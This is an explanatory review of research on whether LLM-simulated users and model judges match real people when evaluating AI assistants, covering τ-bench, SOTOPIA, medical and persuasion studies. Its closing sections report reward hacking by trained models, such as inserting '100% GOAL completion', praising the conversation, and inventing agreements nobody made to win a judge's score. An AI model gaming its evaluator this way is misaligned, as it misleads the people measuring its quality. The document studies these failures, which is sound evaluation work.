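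To compare test-takers, a simulator most needs to respond to differences between them as people would. If simulated customers are equally patient with a rude agent and a courteous one, the two agents may get the same score even though people would prefer one of them. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* measures this sensitivity separately from the overall rate of pushback. Suppose people push back in 10% of messages after agreement and 30% after a challenge. A simulator that pushes back 20% of the time in both cases matches people's average if the cases are equally common, but it has no sensitivity. A simulator with rates of 5% and 25% pushes back too rarely, but its sensitivity is right because the rates differ by the same 20 percentage points as people's.

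Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) tested sensitivity in *ConvApparel* by deliberately making one agent bad. They collected over 4,000 conversations in which people shopped for clothes with an AI assistant. They randomly assigned participants, without telling them, to a helpful assistant or one that misread keywords and gave confusing answers. Afterwards, participants reported how satisfied and frustrated they had felt at each turn.

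Meshi and colleagues then built three simulators from Gemini models. The first had only written instructions, the second also saw examples of similar human conversations, and the third was trained on such conversations. In the crucial test, the second and third simulators were given only conversations between shoppers and the good assistant. When the simulators were paired with the bad assistant, the first stayed polite and patient, while the other two showed more frustration and rejected more suggestions, as people had done.

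Yet a program trained to distinguish real from simulated conversations identified nearly all the simulated ones, including those from the trained simulator. *ConvApparel*, a summary for Google Research (Meshi and Goldman, 2026), attributes this to traces such as flawless grammar and predictable turn-taking. A customer's grammar may not affect how a shopping assistant responds, so a detectable simulator can still be useful unless the AI being tested also detects it and behaves differently.

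### Attempts to build a more realistic customer

The easiest way to make simulated users more realistic is to improve the prompt. Zhou and colleagues used their findings to write one for GPT-5-mini, telling it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors. They tested it on 50 tasks.

| Measure | People | Usual prompt | New prompt |
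|---|---|---|---|
| Polite turns | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Share of words in the first two turns | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Turns expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Turns showing emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Turns containing a long dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
| Error in the agent's success rate | – | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| User-Sim Index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The new prompt made the simulator less polite and less forthcoming, as intended, but also made it express too much uncertainty. The simulator showed less emotion even though the prompt asked for frustration. The index fell by 6.3 points, and the agent's success rate moved further from its rate with people. Zhou and colleagues tried only one such prompt on one model, so a different prompt might do better. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, though, personas written for each scenario made all three prompted models wordier than a generic "human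 user" persona did. GPT-5.2 went from 659 words per conversation with the generic persona to 2,102 with the scenario-specific ones.

A more specific instruction may work better. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* found that limiting what the simulator was supposed to know restored its sensitivity to a challenge, although the simulator still checked facts. Showing it examples of real users' responses did not help.

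Pushing the model's internal state has side effects. In Jeong and colleagues' tests on real dialogues of eight turns, the model under the strongest push predicted that the user would leave early in 67% of dialogues, up from 48%, but it rarely predicted the right turn. In simulated maths tutoring, pushing made messages more like real students' messages but exaggerated the behaviour described in the students' profiles by an average of 17.9 percentage points.

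Naous and colleagues instead trained a model, UserLM-8b, to play users from the start, using about 344,000 real conversations with ChatGPT. For each conversation, GPT-4o wrote a short summary of what the user wanted, leaving out the details. UserLM learned to write the user's next message from that summary and the conversation so far, and to signal when the user would end the conversation. Its opening messages were about as varied as real ones, scoring 94.6% on a measure of word diversity, compared with 94.0% for people and 74.4% for GPT-4o.

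GPT-4o solved 74.6% of coding and maths problems when another GPT-4o played the user, and 57.4% when UserLM did. Naous and colleagues take the lower figure as the more realistic estimate, but they didn't have people attempt the same problems with GPT-4o. The drop shows that UserLM is a harder user to help, but a confused or incoherent simulator would also lower the score.

UserLM did badly in the Carnegie Mellon study, with an index of 62.0. It gave 4.8 identifiers per turn, compared with 2.6 for people, and sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent. The agent succeeded less often with UserLM and the three other specialized models than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' limited ability to follow complex instructions. UserLM had learned from brief summaries, while τ-bench customers have detailed orders and conditions, so it may be realistic in ordinary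 chat but unsuitable for this test.

Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*, trained a simulator with feedback from a model judge. The judge wrote a critique of each attempt, the simulator tried again with the critique, and the researchers trained it on both attempts. The resulting 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.930 on a benchmark based on UserLM's tests, compared with 0.575 for GPT-5.4. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) focused on the ratings that simulators give. In 909 tutoring and writing conversations, its simulators' ratings agreed with real users' ratings better than those of prompted simulators did, though its simulators may still not talk like real users.

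*ARGUS* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) instead controls what the simulator does next by turning the customer's goal into a stack of tasks. If the agent asks for a postcode while the customer is trying to return a bottle, the simulator puts "give postcode" on top of the stack, answers, removes that task and goes back to the return. A language model decides how to update the stack, then writes the message in a separate step. In the retail tasks, the simulated customer violated its instructions in 22% of conversations, compared with 39% to 47% with other methods.

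Zheng and colleagues also counted "illusory successes", in which the agent succeeded even though the simulator had broken its rules, for example by revealing information too early. These made up 34% of successes with ARGUS and 48% to 61% with the other methods. Getting simulators to follow their instructions more closely is valuable for τ-bench, where a good agent can fail because the simulator drops part of its request. But a model judge scored the simulators on whether they followed their goals and rules, without comparing them with human customers, who do forget things and blurt out details. Following instructions more closely makes a simulator realistic only if the instructions describe how people behave.

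### Choosing a simulator by expert opinion

Some benchmark makers have experts choose the simulator. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated users in conversations of up to six turns to test whether AI systems support or harm the wellbeing of teenagers and adults. Five experts from the project rated the realism of six candidate simulators in ten scenarios without knowing which model was which. Claude Sonnet 5 came first and Grok 4.3 second. Ten of the project's experts later rated 86 benchmark conversations and found the simulated user somewhat or very realistic in 81% of them.

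The experts didn't know the models' names, so reputation can't explain their choice, and the later ratings suggest that most conversations had no glaring faults. But the first comparison only judged the models against each other, so the winner could have been the best of a poor group. The experts also judged plausibility without matched conversations with real teenagers for comparison, and plausible simulated users can still be too uniform or react too weakly to what the tested system does. Claude Sonnet 5 was itself one of the ten systems tested, so it played the user in conversations with itself.

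Even if these simulated users sounded exactly like people, they would not be typical users, because Archiwaranguprok and colleagues instruct the simulator to try to make the system fail and to change tactics if it resists. The systems avoided harmful behaviour in 53.1% of the tests for it, which is an estimate for persistent, manipulative users. To estimate how often harm occurs among users in general, an evaluator would also need to know what share of users behave this way.

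## Do scores earned with simulators predict scores earned with people?

A simulator can differ from a person in many ways and still produce the right score, so evaluators also need to compare scores earned with simulators to scores earned with people. If simulators overrate every system by the same amount, their scores are poorly calibrated but rank the systems correctly, and an evaluator can use some human conversations to estimate the excess and subtract it. Simulators can also get the average right but the order wrong. Suppose three systems score 70, 65 and 60 with simulators and 60, 65 and 70 with people. Both averages are 65, but a buyer who chose the system with the best simulated score would get the one that scores worst with people.

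Subtracting a constant can't correct the scores from simulators like these, and the match between their average score and the average with people could easily give false confidence. A study can measure calibration with only one test-taker, but it needs several to measure rank agreement. Even with three, a simulator that ranked them at random would get the order right one time in six.

### Errors that cancel out

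An average can hide poor calibration even for a single system. Suppose an agent completes 20% of hard tasks and 80% of easy ones with simulated customers, but 40% of hard tasks and 60% of easy ones with people. If half the tasks are hard, its overall success rate is 50% either way, although both simulated rates are wrong by 20 points. If a company whose customers mostly bring hard problems relied on the simulated rates, it would expect the agent to do much worse than it actually would.

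Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, use a measure in which such errors can't cancel. They group tasks by difficulty and average the size of the error at each level, ignoring its direction:

calibration error = Σ wᵢ × |hᵢ − sᵢ|

Here hᵢ is the success rate with people at difficulty level *i*, sᵢ is the rate with simulators, and wᵢ is the share of the human conversations at that level. In the example above, the calibration error is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 20 = 20 points, even though the two averages are equal.

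The formula ignores the direction of each difference, so chance differences add up instead of cancelling out. Two groups of people who behave alike will still get slightly different success rates, so their calibration error will be above zero. Zhou and colleagues used the same measure in the Carnegie Mellon study of τ-bench and found an error of 8.1 points between groups of people. A simulator's error should be compared with a figure like that, not with zero.

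### Four countries, one simulated customer

Seshadri and colleagues recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play τ-bench's retail customers, with GPT-4o as the agent throughout. The American participants were White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, in three age groups. Each combination of dialect and age had about 40 people, except the oldest speakers of African American Vernacular English, who numbered 22. About 40 people took part from each of the other countries, all aged 18 to 34.

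To choose the tasks, the researchers ran the benchmark five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They took three tasks from each of six levels of success, from tasks the agent never completed to tasks it completed every time. Each participant did four of these 18 tasks.

The agent's success rate varied with the model that simulated the customer. Over all 115 retail tasks, the agent succeeded in 67.0% of conversations when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures are not comparable with the human results, because the 18 tasks that people did were harder on average.

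On those 18 tasks, the agent succeeded in 50.0% of conversations with simulated customers and 45.2% with American participants. The averages differ by less than 5 points, but the calibration error is 15.1. The agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks it never completed with simulated customers, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks it completed in 60% of simulated runs.

| Participants | Success rate | Calibration error |
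|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| US, Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

Average success rates can be close even when the calibration error is large. In the first row, the agent's success rate with speakers of Standard American English was within a point of its rate with simulators, but the calibration error was 11.7.

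The 11-point gap between the two American dialects remained significant after Seshadri and colleagues accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among people over 55, at 52.1% against 33.4%, though the second figure comes from the group of 22. The differences between countries were not significant. With speakers of African American Vernacular English, the agent more often took the right kind of action with the wrong details, such as exchanging an item for the wrong version. The study can't show that their wording caused this, because the two groups differed in race as well as dialect.

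Since these groups get different results from the same agent, one simulated customer can't be well calibrated to all of them. Seshadri and colleagues tried to fix this by telling the simulator whom to play, giving it a typical first name and a home city. The calibration error fell by 7.9 points for Indian participants, rose by 8.6 for Kenyans and hardly changed for Nigerians. They sorted the tasks into new difficulty levels each time, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

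### Why two studies of the same benchmark disagree

The Carnegie Mellon study of 451 people found that most general-purpose simulators made the agent look better than it was. *Lost in Simulation* reports that simulated customers were too harsh on the hardest tasks and too lenient on others. On average, they were slightly too lenient for most groups, which partly agrees with the Carnegie Mellon result. The way the researchers sorted the tasks may explain part of the harshness on the hardest ones.

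Regression to the mean can make simulators seem biased even when an agent does equally well with simulators and people. If an agent has a 50% chance of completing every task with either, then in five simulated runs per task it will fail all five on about 3% of tasks and complete all five on about another 3%. An evaluator who retests those tasks with people will find a success rate of about 50% on both kinds. She may conclude that simulators underestimate success on hard tasks and overestimate it on easy ones, but new simulated runs would also have given about 50%.

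Seshadri and colleagues used the same five runs to sort the tasks into difficulty levels and to calculate the simulated success rates. The simulated rate at the lowest level was therefore 0% by construction, and the rate with people could only match or exceed it. When the researchers told the simulator to be less polite, 11 of the 18 tasks changed level, which they took as a sign that difficulty depends on the prompt. But a task with a 50% chance of success would change level in about three quarters of repeats with the same prompt.

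Chance is a poor explanation for the gap on the tasks where the agent scored 60% with the simulator. Its average with that simulator over all 115 tasks was about 68%, so new simulated runs on the 60% tasks should have scored 60% or a little higher. With people, the agent scored 39.0% on them. This suggests that the simulators were too lenient on these tasks, though there were only three.

Zhou and colleagues sorted their tasks by the agent's average success over all 31 simulators, which is much more stable. Their study also differed in using GPT-5.2 as the agent, including airline bookings among the tasks and screening out poor role-play. Seshadri and colleagues had removed names and personality traits from the customers' instructions. GPT-4o played the customer in both studies, and its calibration error was 9.6 in the Carnegie Mellon study and 15.1 with the American participants in *Lost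 in Simulation*. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a simulator's error in one study holds for another agent, set of tasks or group of people.

### Do simulators put assistants in the right order?

In each of these studies, people talked to only one agent, so neither study can show whether simulators rank agents correctly. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) collected 909 conversations between 107 crowd workers and nine AI assistants. In about half, the worker chose a maths problem and solved it with the assistant as a tutor. In the rest, the worker chose a topic and wrote an email or letter, a blog post or a piece of creative writing with the assistant's help. The conversations took more than 20 minutes on average, and afterwards the workers rated the interaction from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then played the same users in conversations with the same assistants and rated those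 conversations too.

The main measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation. If there are no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

where *n* is the number of things ranked and *d* is the difference between the two ranks of each one. Identical orders give 1, unrelated orders give about 0, and a complete reversal, like 70, 65, 60 against 60, 65, 70, gives −1.

| Agreement with people's ratings of the interaction | Maths tutoring | Writing documents |
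|---|---|---|
| Simulated user without a profile | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Simulated user with a profile | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Real user, with GPT-4o giving the rating | 0.83 | 0.89 |

A profile describes how a particular person behaved, such as the length of their messages, how often they asked for clarification and how they gave feedback. For documents, the best profile also included the person's background and preferences. Profiles made the simulated users much less wordy. In tutoring, simulated users wrote about 90 words per message without profiles and 24 with them, compared with 16 for people.

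In the last row of the table, GPT-4o rated the workers' own conversations, so only the rating was artificial. The drop in agreement from that row to the one above it roughly measures the effect of also replacing the user. The drop is small for tutoring and considerable for documents.

The 0.77 is limited evidence that simulators can rank assistants, because Dou and colleagues calculated it by ranking 27 groups rather than nine assistants. Each group was one assistant at one level of maths difficulty or with one type of document. If people and simulators both give lower ratings when the maths is harder, the correlation rises even if the simulators can't tell one assistant from another. For documents, people rated all the assistants about equally except for two small Phi-3 models, so part of the agreement may come from spotting those two, which is little help to someone choosing between good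 assistants.

The profiles are a more serious problem. GPT-4o extracted each one from the same conversation that the simulator was supposed to reproduce. If a tutor explained badly, the student probably asked for clarification more often, and the profile would describe a student who asks for clarification. The simulator would then act confused with that tutor, which might lower the rating. Some of the agreement could therefore come from people's own reactions to the assistant, passed on through the profile. The best profile for tutoring contained only the student's style of interaction, which is consistent with this. Taking each profile from the same person's conversation with a different assistant would remove the problem.

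However, the human ratings are noisy, so no simulator could agree with them perfectly, and this makes the simulators look worse than they are. When two workers had the same tutor and the same maths problem, they gave different ratings 85% of the time, and in 35% of cases only one of them reached the right answer.

Dou and colleagues then ranked 18 assistants, and GPT-5 came first. They used the same set of profiles for every assistant, rather than giving each one the profiles of its own users. But the correlation of 0.77 came from matched profiles and mostly older assistants, so it doesn't show how well people would agree with the new ranking. The method is cheap, at 9 cents for a simulated tutoring conversation compared with $5.33 for a human one.

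### Simulated patients

Unlike customers returning a water bottle, who know what they want, people who feel ill may not know which facts matter, so an assistant has to ask for those facts and then explain its advice clearly. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how well LLMs do this with 1,298 people in the United Kingdom.

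Each participant read scenarios that cast them as a patient and described their symptoms, life and medical history. They chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions that had influenced their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a web search or a health website. The researchers later repeated the experiment with a language model playing the participant.

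| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated participant helped by a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Person helped by a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a model's help were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and worse at naming relevant conditions. Tests with simulated participants overestimated people's success by at least 26 points on naming conditions and 13 on choosing what to do.

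In the conversations with people, information was lost in both directions. Bean and colleagues read 30 of them closely and found that in 16, the person's first message left out information the model needed. The person mentioned further symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. The models named a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, but at most about a third of people's final answers contained one. The models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, most of them wrong, and people were not very good at picking out the right ones.

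The simulated participants had instructions to act as patients with no medical knowledge, but a language model still has that knowledge while playing the role. It can probably recognize which symptoms are worth mentioning and which suggestion fits them, the two steps at which people failed. Someone testing a medical assistant with such a patient would miss much of what makes the assistant's job difficult. An assistant that had learned to ask better questions might also score little higher, because the simulated patient would already have volunteered the answers.

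Bean and colleagues also asked whether simulated participants could predict which scenarios people would find hard. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated participants always or never chose the right course of action, whereas people's results varied. For GPT-4o, a line predicting people's scores from simulated ones had a slope of 0.33, with a margin of error of 0.25. Bean and colleagues call this weakly predictive, which may understate the relationship. Because nearly all the simulated scores were 0% or 100%, the slope means that people scored about 33 percentage points higher on scenarios the simulated participants got right. However, the true difference could be from about 8 to 58 points, and for Llama 3 and Command R+ the margins of error included zero. For naming conditions, simulated scores showed no relationship to people's scores.

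These slopes compare scenarios, so they don't show whether testing with simulated patients would have identified the best of the three models. There was also little difference to detect, since people chose the right course of action about equally often with all three. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better with real patients.

### Persuasion and emotional support

Researchers can measure persuasion without asking anyone to play a part, because participants already have opinions. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text with an AI system or a human persuader. The researchers compared the results with those of people who had chatted about something unrelated. Their four experiments involved 18,978 conversations with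 6,923 people.

In the first experiment, elite competitive debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 points more than the unrelated chat did, and the AI systems beat the debaters by 4.6 points. In the last experiment, the persuaders asked people to give real money to Save the Children, and AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers.

A simulated listener might get the size of such effects wrong because the AI's advantage apparently came from supplying a lot of information quickly. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. People may skim a long message or lose interest, while a language model processes every word, so nobody could trust a simulated listener's scores unless it responded to long messages as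 people do.

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) compared human and simulated listeners directly. GPT-5 tried to change people's minds about claims such as "Social media are making people stupid", and after each message the people reported how strongly they agreed. The researchers then built several simulated listeners. One was a language model with ordinary instructions. Another tracked its beliefs in a Bayesian network, a set of linked claims with a probability for each. This listener uses a language model to split the persuader's message into arguments, adjusts the probabilities of the beliefs each argument concerns, and then uses the model to write a reply that fits the new beliefs.

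Moore and colleagues tested whether the simulated listeners responded differently to good and bad persuasion by using a deliberately poor persuader that only repeated that the claim was true, or false. On a 100-point scale, the ordinary model shifted 7.6 points more for this persuader than for GPT-5, while the Bayesian listener shifted 6.9 points less. In one conversation about internet censorship, the ordinary model's belief stayed at about 3 out of 100 after GPT-5's arguments, but repetition moved it to 92.

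This also changed the rankings. Moore and colleagues tried the poor persuader and five leading language models on each simulated listener. The poor persuader came second of the six with the ordinary model and last with the Bayesian listener. At least one of these rankings must be badly wrong for human listeners, presumably the one in which repetition beats most of the arguments. But the human participants faced only GPT-5, so there is no human ranking to check against.

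Moore and colleagues measured how well each simulated listener predicted the beliefs of 76 people after a conversation about one particular claim. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was only slightly lower for the Bayesian listener (0.143) than for the ordinary model (0.145). Predicting each person's beliefs from those of another person with similar starting beliefs gave an error of 0.151. The ordinary model therefore seemed adequate when the persuader was competent, and its weakness appeared only with an incompetent one. An evaluator who validates a simulator only with good systems could easily miss that weakness. Moore and colleagues regard their findings as provisional because the samples were small.

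*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) used online discussions in which the person who had posted an opinion confirmed whether a reply had changed it. Language models gave less weight to emotional appeals and more to signs of credibility than these people did. Compatible with this, Moore and colleagues found that messages that relied on authority went with *less* change in people's beliefs, though the group had only 32 people and the result was only just significant. A persuader that keeps citing experts may therefore score better with simulated listeners than it would with people. The simulator's instructions also affect the score, since all the models in the online-discussion study became harder to persuade when told to judge the exchange as observers instead of playing the person who had posted.

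Emotional support is harder to validate, because the outcome that matters is whether a distressed person feels better or better understood. *MentalHospital* (2026) tested 12 language models, 8 clinicians and 14 medical trainees in a virtual psychiatric setting. The best model scored 2.16 for expressed empathy and the clinicians averaged 1.22, although the clinicians interviewed more professionally. Real patients might not feel better understood by the model, though. A clinician may see little reason to comfort a patient who doesn't exist, whereas a model may write the same sympathetic sentences to anyone. If so, the virtual setting underestimates the clinicians' empathy. To find out, researchers would need to have real patients talk to the same models and clinicians, and then ask the patients how they felt.

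### How good a standard is a paid role-player?

In the τ-bench studies and the medical study, the people were paid participants working from a script. These role-players differ from real customers and patients, so when an AI system scores differently with them than with a simulator, the simulator may not be the only source of error, although evaluators tend to blame it.

Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers and decided who was at fault. The agent alone was at fault in 24.5% of the failures with people and 48.9% of those with simulators. The person alone was at fault in 62.2% of the failures with people, while the simulated customer alone was at fault in 40.0% of the failures with simulators. They attribute the difference to the ambiguity, misunderstandings and partial compliance that people bring to a conversation.

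Real customers are certainly ambiguous, but they have no script to get wrong. In one task, the participant has to exchange a skateboard for a shorter one made of bamboo, choosing the most expensive if there are several. If the participant forgets the part about price, they end up with the wrong skateboard and the agent scores 0, whereas a real customer who asked for a cheaper one would simply have changed her mind.

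Slips like these could reverse the conclusion about average scores. With American participants, 54.8% of conversations failed. If the participant alone was at fault in 62.2% of those failures, as in the sample, then about 34% of all conversations failed because of the participant alone. The agent's success rate was only 4.8 points higher with simulators than with these participants. So if one in seven of the participants' failures was a slip that a real customer wouldn't have made, and the agent would otherwise have succeeded, the simulators were not too lenient on average.

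Scripts also contain far less than a real customer knows about her own order, and Seshadri and colleagues told participants to behave naturally but not to invent any information. People in these studies also have less at stake than real customers and patients. Bean and colleagues point out that their participants didn't feel the urgency and stress of a real illness. A frightened patient might read the advice more carefully than someone earning £2.25 for a survey, or might describe the symptoms less clearly, and it is hard to say which effect would be larger.

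Some studies come closer to real life by letting participants bring something of their own. Dou and colleagues' workers picked the problem or topic, and Moore and colleagues asked some participants for a decision they were really facing, such as whether to leave a job. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants had their own opinions and gave away real money. But the evaluator loses control in these studies. Nobody can specify the correct final state of a stranger's blog post in advance, so the studies have to rely on ratings or reported beliefs instead of a strict rule like τ-bench's.

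Role-players are probably a better standard for rank agreement than for calibration. If their mistakes lower every agent's score by the same amount, the scores are wrong but the ranking is still right. However, the mistakes may lower some agents' scores more than others'. An agent that reads the whole request back before acting will catch some of them, so this habit would raise its score more with forgetful role-players than with customers who know what they want.

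## Can a model judge how well the conversation went?

An evaluator has to turn the conversation into a score, whoever plays the other person. In SOTOPIA's phone sale, a rule could compare the agreed price with Giselle's target of $454. It would apply the same standard to every buyer, but it wouldn't detect whether she had bullied Zane into the deal. An outside model judge reads the transcript and both characters' private goals, so it can rate her manner as well as the price. But it has only the text, and it may favour some kinds of text over others. Human raters usually read the same transcript. They can apply a person's sense of what is rude or kind, but they get tired and disagree with each other.

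The simulator can also score the conversation. The model that played Zane can report how Zane feels about the sale, which a rule can't check and a transcript may not reveal. But Zane isn't real, so the model can't be right or wrong about his feelings, and its report is useful only if it matches what a person in his place would have felt.

### How closely GPT-4 matched human raters

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-4 as an outside judge of SOTOPIA. Crowd workers rated each character in 200 sampled episodes on the seven scales, without knowing whether a person or a model had played it. The researchers then compared the average of several workers' ratings for each character with GPT-4's score.

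| Scale | Correlation, models playing | Correlation, people playing |
|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Financial and material benefits | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Relationship | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Believability | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Social rules | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Knowledge | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Secret | 0.22 | – |

A correlation of 0.71 means GPT-4's scores account for about half of the variance in the human scores, while 0.22 means about 5%. Goals are probably easier to judge because many end in a visible event, such as a sale. The figure for secrets may make GPT-4 look like a worse judge than it was, because models seldom lost points for leaking a secret and a correlation depends on variation in the scores. In the hard tasks, GPT-4 gave people an average secret score of 0, the maximum, which may explain why there is no correlation for them at all.

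The workers agreed with each other only moderately (a kappa of 0.503, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so no judge could have matched them perfectly. When GPT-4 disagreed with them, it tended to give the higher score, most often on social rules and secrets, where a judge is supposed to catch misconduct. Correlations don't reveal this leniency. GPT-5.1 was also lenient on most questions in the 451-person study of simulated customers.

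### Comparing AI systems with people

When people played the characters, the correlation fell on four of the six scales that have both figures. (Zhou and colleagues say it held up only for goal completion, but their figures also show a rise for social rules.) Part of the fall may be due to people varying less in believability, rather than to GPT-4 judging them less well. Nearly all people sound natural, whereas the models of 2023 ranged from fluent to barely coherent.

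The fall is still a problem for comparing an AI system's social skill with a person's. If GPT-4's errors in scoring people are random, they will average out over many conversations. If it consistently scores people as cold because they are brief, the errors won't average out, and a correlation can't show which kind of error it makes. People wrote 16.8 words per turn and usually answered directly, while GPT-4 wrote 45.5 and first restated what the other character had said. A judge that gives long, attentive replies higher scores would underrate people.

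GPT-4 showed no such bias on goal completion, where it gave people a larger lead over GPT-4 than the human raters did. Comparisons of AI systems with people are therefore most reliable when they concern goal completion. SOTOPIA's overall average is less reliable because it weights all dimensions equally, including believability and knowledge, on which GPT-4 and the human raters agreed least when rating people.

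### Why evaluators use model judges anyway

A model judge applies the same instructions to every transcript, and with its randomness turned down it gives the same transcript nearly the same score each time. Its scores can also be about as close to human scores as one person's are to another's. In the 2023 comparison, more than 74% of GPT-4's scores fell within a standard deviation of the human score, and on most scales they typically lay within the range of the individual workers' ratings.

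The cost of human ratings matters most in training. *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained small models on 2,057 moments from SOTOPIA-style conversations, with 16 attempted replies to each. Rating every reply once takes 32,912 judgments. Human ratings would cost over $65,000 at the two dollars or more that SOTOPIA paid for each.

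However, a new judge needs its own comparison with human ratings. Wang, Li and colleagues used GPT-4o as their main judge and justified the choice by the 2023 results, which came from the older GPT-4. They also scored two of their trained systems with Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.1 70B, and cautioned that nobody had validated either one against human ratings on SOTOPIA. All three judges gave the same system the higher score on the hard tasks, by 0.14 to 0.41 points. But the lower-scoring system got 7.00 from Claude and 8.44 from Llama, and that 1.44-point difference between judges is far larger than the gap between the two systems.

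### Training on a judge's ratings

In *SOTOPIA-π*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4's ratings to train a system as well as to test it. They started with Mistral-7B, a small open model, and had GPT-4 invent 100 new social tasks for each round of training. First they trained Mistral to imitate conversations between two copies of GPT-4. Then they had the trained model talk to itself and trained it again on those conversations. In both steps, they kept only conversations in which GPT-4 had rated goal completion highly.

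They tested the result on SOTOPIA's hard scenarios, with GPT-3.5 as the partner.

| Test-taker | Goal score, GPT-4 as judge | Goal score, human raters | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 5.89 | 5.25 | 0.64 |
| Trained Mistral-7B | 5.71 | 4.29 | 1.42 |

GPT-4 rated the small model almost as high as its teacher, but human raters scored it nearly a full point below the teacher. The gap between GPT-4's ratings and the human ratings grew as training went on. Training did improve the model, though GPT-4 exaggerated how much. The human raters also found that the model achieved its goals better than before, and they scored it 2.05 points higher for believability and 1.91 points higher for relationship.

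This can happen with any imperfect judge. Suppose a judge's score is the conversation's true quality plus an error unrelated to quality. If we pick out conversations that score well, we will get some that are good and some that the judge overrated. With normally distributed scores, the expected advantage in quality is

expected gain in quality = r² × gain in the judge's score

where r is the correlation between the judge's scores and true quality. If we treat the human ratings as the truth, r is 0.71 for goal completion, and conversations that GPT-4 rates two points above average should be only about one point better. With the 0.22 for secrets, they would be about 0.1 points better.

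Training can do worse than this formula predicts. A model trained on the selected conversations learns whatever they have in common, including the habits that led the judge to overrate them. It then repeats those habits consistently, so the judge's errors no longer average out. The correlation of 0.71 came from conversations by models that nobody had trained to get high ratings from GPT-4, and there is no reason to expect it to hold for a model trained that way. Developers call it *reward hacking* when a score rises without the quality it is supposed to measure.

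The same thing can happen with a simulated partner. Repetition alone swayed Moore and colleagues' ordinary simulated listener more than GPT-5's arguments did, so a system trained to persuade that listener would learn to repeat itself. Human raters might not notice this from the transcript, because the listener did change its mind. Finding a simulator's errors usually takes new conversations with people, whereas people can find a judge's errors by rereading the transcripts.

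### Do people agree that the trained systems improved?

Wang, Li and colleagues trained models to decide how long to reason before each reply. They used *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries out replies and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The researchers collected examples of reward hacking. Some replies included the phrase "100% GOAL completion", and others contained praise for the conversation, claims of consensus before any discussion, or summaries of an agreement that nobody had made. Replies also grew longer without getting more strategic, until the researchers penalized length.

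To make overfitting to one judge less likely, they trained with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge and tested with GPT-4o. Three raters then compared transcripts from the final system with transcripts from three alternatives, without knowing which was which. The raters preferred the final system for goals, relationships and material benefits, and the researchers found no reward hacking in it. The raters agreed with each other in about 73% of comparisons.

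This is better evidence than a model's ratings alone, but the alternatives were other trained systems, so it doesn't confirm the paper's claim that its model beat GPT-4o by 15.6% on hard tasks. The size of that lead also depends on the conversation partner. The trained Llama model scored 8.06 and GPT-4o 6.97 when each talked to a copy of itself. With GPT-4o as the partner for both, the trained model scored 7.68, which cuts its lead by about a third. The raters also read only conversations between models, so their ratings don't show how the system would do with a person.

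In *Sotopia-RL*, Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025) tried to make the reward harder to exploit. GPT-4o reads a whole conversation and assigns each utterance a share of the credit between 0 and 1, which they multiply by the conversation's score. They do this for several SOTOPIA scales and average the results, so a reply can earn credit for building a relationship even if it doesn't advance the goal. They argue that using several scales reduces reward hacking, which is plausible when a trick that raises one score doesn't raise the others. It won't help with a habit that the judge overrates on every scale. They also report that different models largely agree on which utterances deserve credit, but models can agree because they share a bias.

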